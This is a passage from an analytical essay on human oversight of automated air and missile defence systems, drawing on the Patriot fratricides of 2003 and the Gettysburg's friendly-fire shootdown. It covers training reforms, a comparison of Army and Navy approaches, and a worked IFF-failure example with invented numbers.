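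This rule has two serious weaknesses. An anti-ship missile can fly much like a jet, so the crew would lose time against a real attack. An enemy who learned the rule could also jam the source that triggers it. The rule needs a means of enforcement too, as the Flight 752 case suggests.

A cease-fire call is the last safeguard, and everyone on watch should be able to make one. On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a cease-fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "bittersweet". On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group's lawyer was among the first on the carrier to notice the mistake. If the lawyer could have ordered a cease-fire directly, the second jet might have been safer, but only if the order had reached the cruiser within about a minute.

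False calls to stop firing also do harm. In the earlier example of a missile 30 km away, a crew with instant communications had only 13 seconds to spare. A call that stops fire at one track would do less damage than one that stops all of the ship's fire.

### What the Army changed after 2003

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) repeats the two main recommendations the Army Research Laboratory made in 2004. The Army should redefine the operators' job so that they had real oversight, and it should reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board agreed, and wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". By 2011, the Army had adopted the parts of this advice that involved equipment more readily than the rest.

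| Proposal | Result by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Require consent instead of automatic fire | Adopted as the Weapon Safe setting |
| Give units separate training equipment | Units could acquire it |
| Build training around *deliberate practice*, with feedback from experts on specific weaknesses | A successful demonstration, but little follow-up |
| Keep crews in their jobs long enough to become expert | Personnel rules still worked against it |

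Hawley considered deliberate practice the most important of the training reforms. The laboratory demonstrated it with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit and judged the results positive, but the people judging had also designed the training. The evidence that the usual training wasn't enough is better. Crews often arrived at an advanced training centre needing so much remedial work that they couldn't yet use what it offered. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that soldiers preparing to test Patriot's new software completed their training events without meeting the performance objectives.

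A training record can therefore have the same problem as an approval log. It shows that a crew finished an exercise, but not that the crew could have caught an error in it.

Repeating the false tracks and misidentified jets of 2003 in exercises wouldn't be enough either. Hawley and Mares regard them as examples of a larger class of surprises, and want crews to learn that the software is usually right but sometimes wrong. This is hard to teach, since a few dramatic failures in training could make soldiers distrust good recommendations. Exercises with planted errors could help if most of the software's recommendations were correct.

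Hawley says that operators need several years of full-time effort to reach even a solid working standard, but the Army kept moving soldiers between jobs. New equipment meant to give operators more control created a continuing need for more training, which mildly surprised the laboratory.

### Is Aegis still the better model?

In November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet, Kahn and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify targets and fire without human approval. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default in combat, whereas the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify a track and generally preferred their judgment to the computer's.

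The Navy's model also has risks. Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show the risks of relying on people, and the Gettysburg adds a further problem. There, the Navy's approach worked as intended in one respect, since people decided to fire and no automatic mode overruled them. But those people depended on technology for the evidence, and the investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, according to Air Force Times.

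The Navy had known about this weakness for decades. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised crews to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that didn't answer. If time was short, however, it said "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." So a crew in a hurry was to assume that a silent contact was hostile, even though faulty equipment could have caused the silence.

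The Navy's approach also requires a lot of practice. According to Hawley and Mares, more than ten years of research after the Vincennes led the Navy to conclude that crews need deep expertise, practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and training as teams. But the Gettysburg and the Truman spent nearly 60% of their time at sea on the deployment apart. One strike group official complained that their short joint exercise gave them no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. A senior Navy official also said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled, according to Breaking Defense. Such a shortage makes an approach that depends on skilled teams harder to sustain, though it doesn't show that understaffing caused the shootdown.

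One accident can't show which service is safer. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and over 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. A fair comparison would also need to count the friendly aircraft that Aegis and Patriot crews encountered and correctly left alone. The case for the Navy's emphasis on expertise and more selective automation still seems good, and much stronger than the case for assuming that a ship is safe because people make the decisions.

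The Navy can change Aegis software quickly. Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reported that destroyers in the Red Sea had received updates by March, but the IFF problem remained in December. TWZ reports that the Navy has since paid for Aegis corrections and started 15 initiatives through its combat training organisation. The Navy has not said publicly whether crews now catch more errors, which is a better measure than the number of initiatives.

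Equipment problems continued into 2025. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), rates one version of Aegis as not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability. Testers also continued to find problems with the display system and the main radar. In March 2025, they found faults in both Aegis and the sensor-sharing network when the cruiser Chosin tracked targets while sharing data with a destroyer. These results don't show whether the IFF correction worked. A direct test would be to disable IFF without warning during an exercise and count how many friendly aircraft the crew tried to shoot down.

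The Gettysburg investigators also recommended sending their report to dozens of units. Sharing a report this way takes little effort and could matter a lot, as the unshared warning from the Patriot battery in Jordan suggests.

### One watch with a failing IFF system

Suppose a cruiser is guarding a carrier at night when its IFF equipment starts to lose 60% of replies. This example uses invented numbers to show how the remedies could work together and interfere with one another.

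| Time | Event | Remedy | Cost or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The watch is due to change while jets are returning | The watch leader postpones the handover | A tired crew stays on |
| 21:04 | IFF starts to lose replies | Software checks whether known friends are answering | A sensitive check gives false alarms |
| 21:06 | The software detects the fault | The display gives one warning, and automatic labelling stops | The crew has to identify some aircraft itself |
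| 21:15 | An unknown track appears 30 km away | The operator judges it first, then reads the evidence and calls the carrier | The checks use most of the available time |

Five jets are reporting their positions over Link 16, which identifies them to the software as friendly. The software queries each jet once a minute, and 2% of replies are missing even when IFF works. If it raises an alarm whenever at least two of the five jets fail to reply, it has a 91% chance of detecting a fault in the first minute, but it also raises about 1.4 false alarms in a six-hour watch. If it requires three missing replies, the chance of detection is 68% in the first minute and 90% within two minutes, and false alarms occur only about once in 36 watches.

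The slower check is probably better. In a dissertation on air traffic conflict alarms, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks. Alerts that indicated how likely the danger was didn't eliminate this effect, and sounds distracted people from what they were doing. The crew of the USS Stark had switched off the sound of an alarm they found annoying.

Limiting the number of warnings and manual checks also helps. If 20 aircraft each triggered an IFF alert every minute and each alert took three seconds to read, reading them would take up all of one person's time. A single warning about the IFF system gives the crew the information they need. Similarly, if identifying an aircraft manually takes 12 seconds, identifying all 20 takes four minutes, while identifying only the four without a Link 16 position takes 48 seconds.

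At 21:15, the unknown track could be a jet or a missile. If it is a missile like the one in the earlier example, the crew has 48 seconds to decide. The operator spends 10 seconds judging the track without the aid's label and 5 reading the evidence. The panel lists "all friendly aircraft have landed" as an assumption, so the operator calls the carrier, which takes 25 seconds to answer that two jets are still in the air. That leaves 8 seconds, so a compulsory 10-second pause for reflection would have delayed the answer past the deadline.

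If the carrier doesn't answer, the remedies conflict more seriously. The rule on firing authority requires the crew to wait for confirmation, but waiting past the deadline means accepting a possible hit. In the Gettysburg example, which had the same IFF fault, a silent aircraft's 29% chance of being hostile was well above the threshold for firing. On those figures, a rule that forbade firing at the deadline would lose more lives on average than it saved. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand whether firing authority returns at the deadline, and for which targets. While waiting, the crew can prepare its defences, as the Coontz did, and keep calling the jets by radio.
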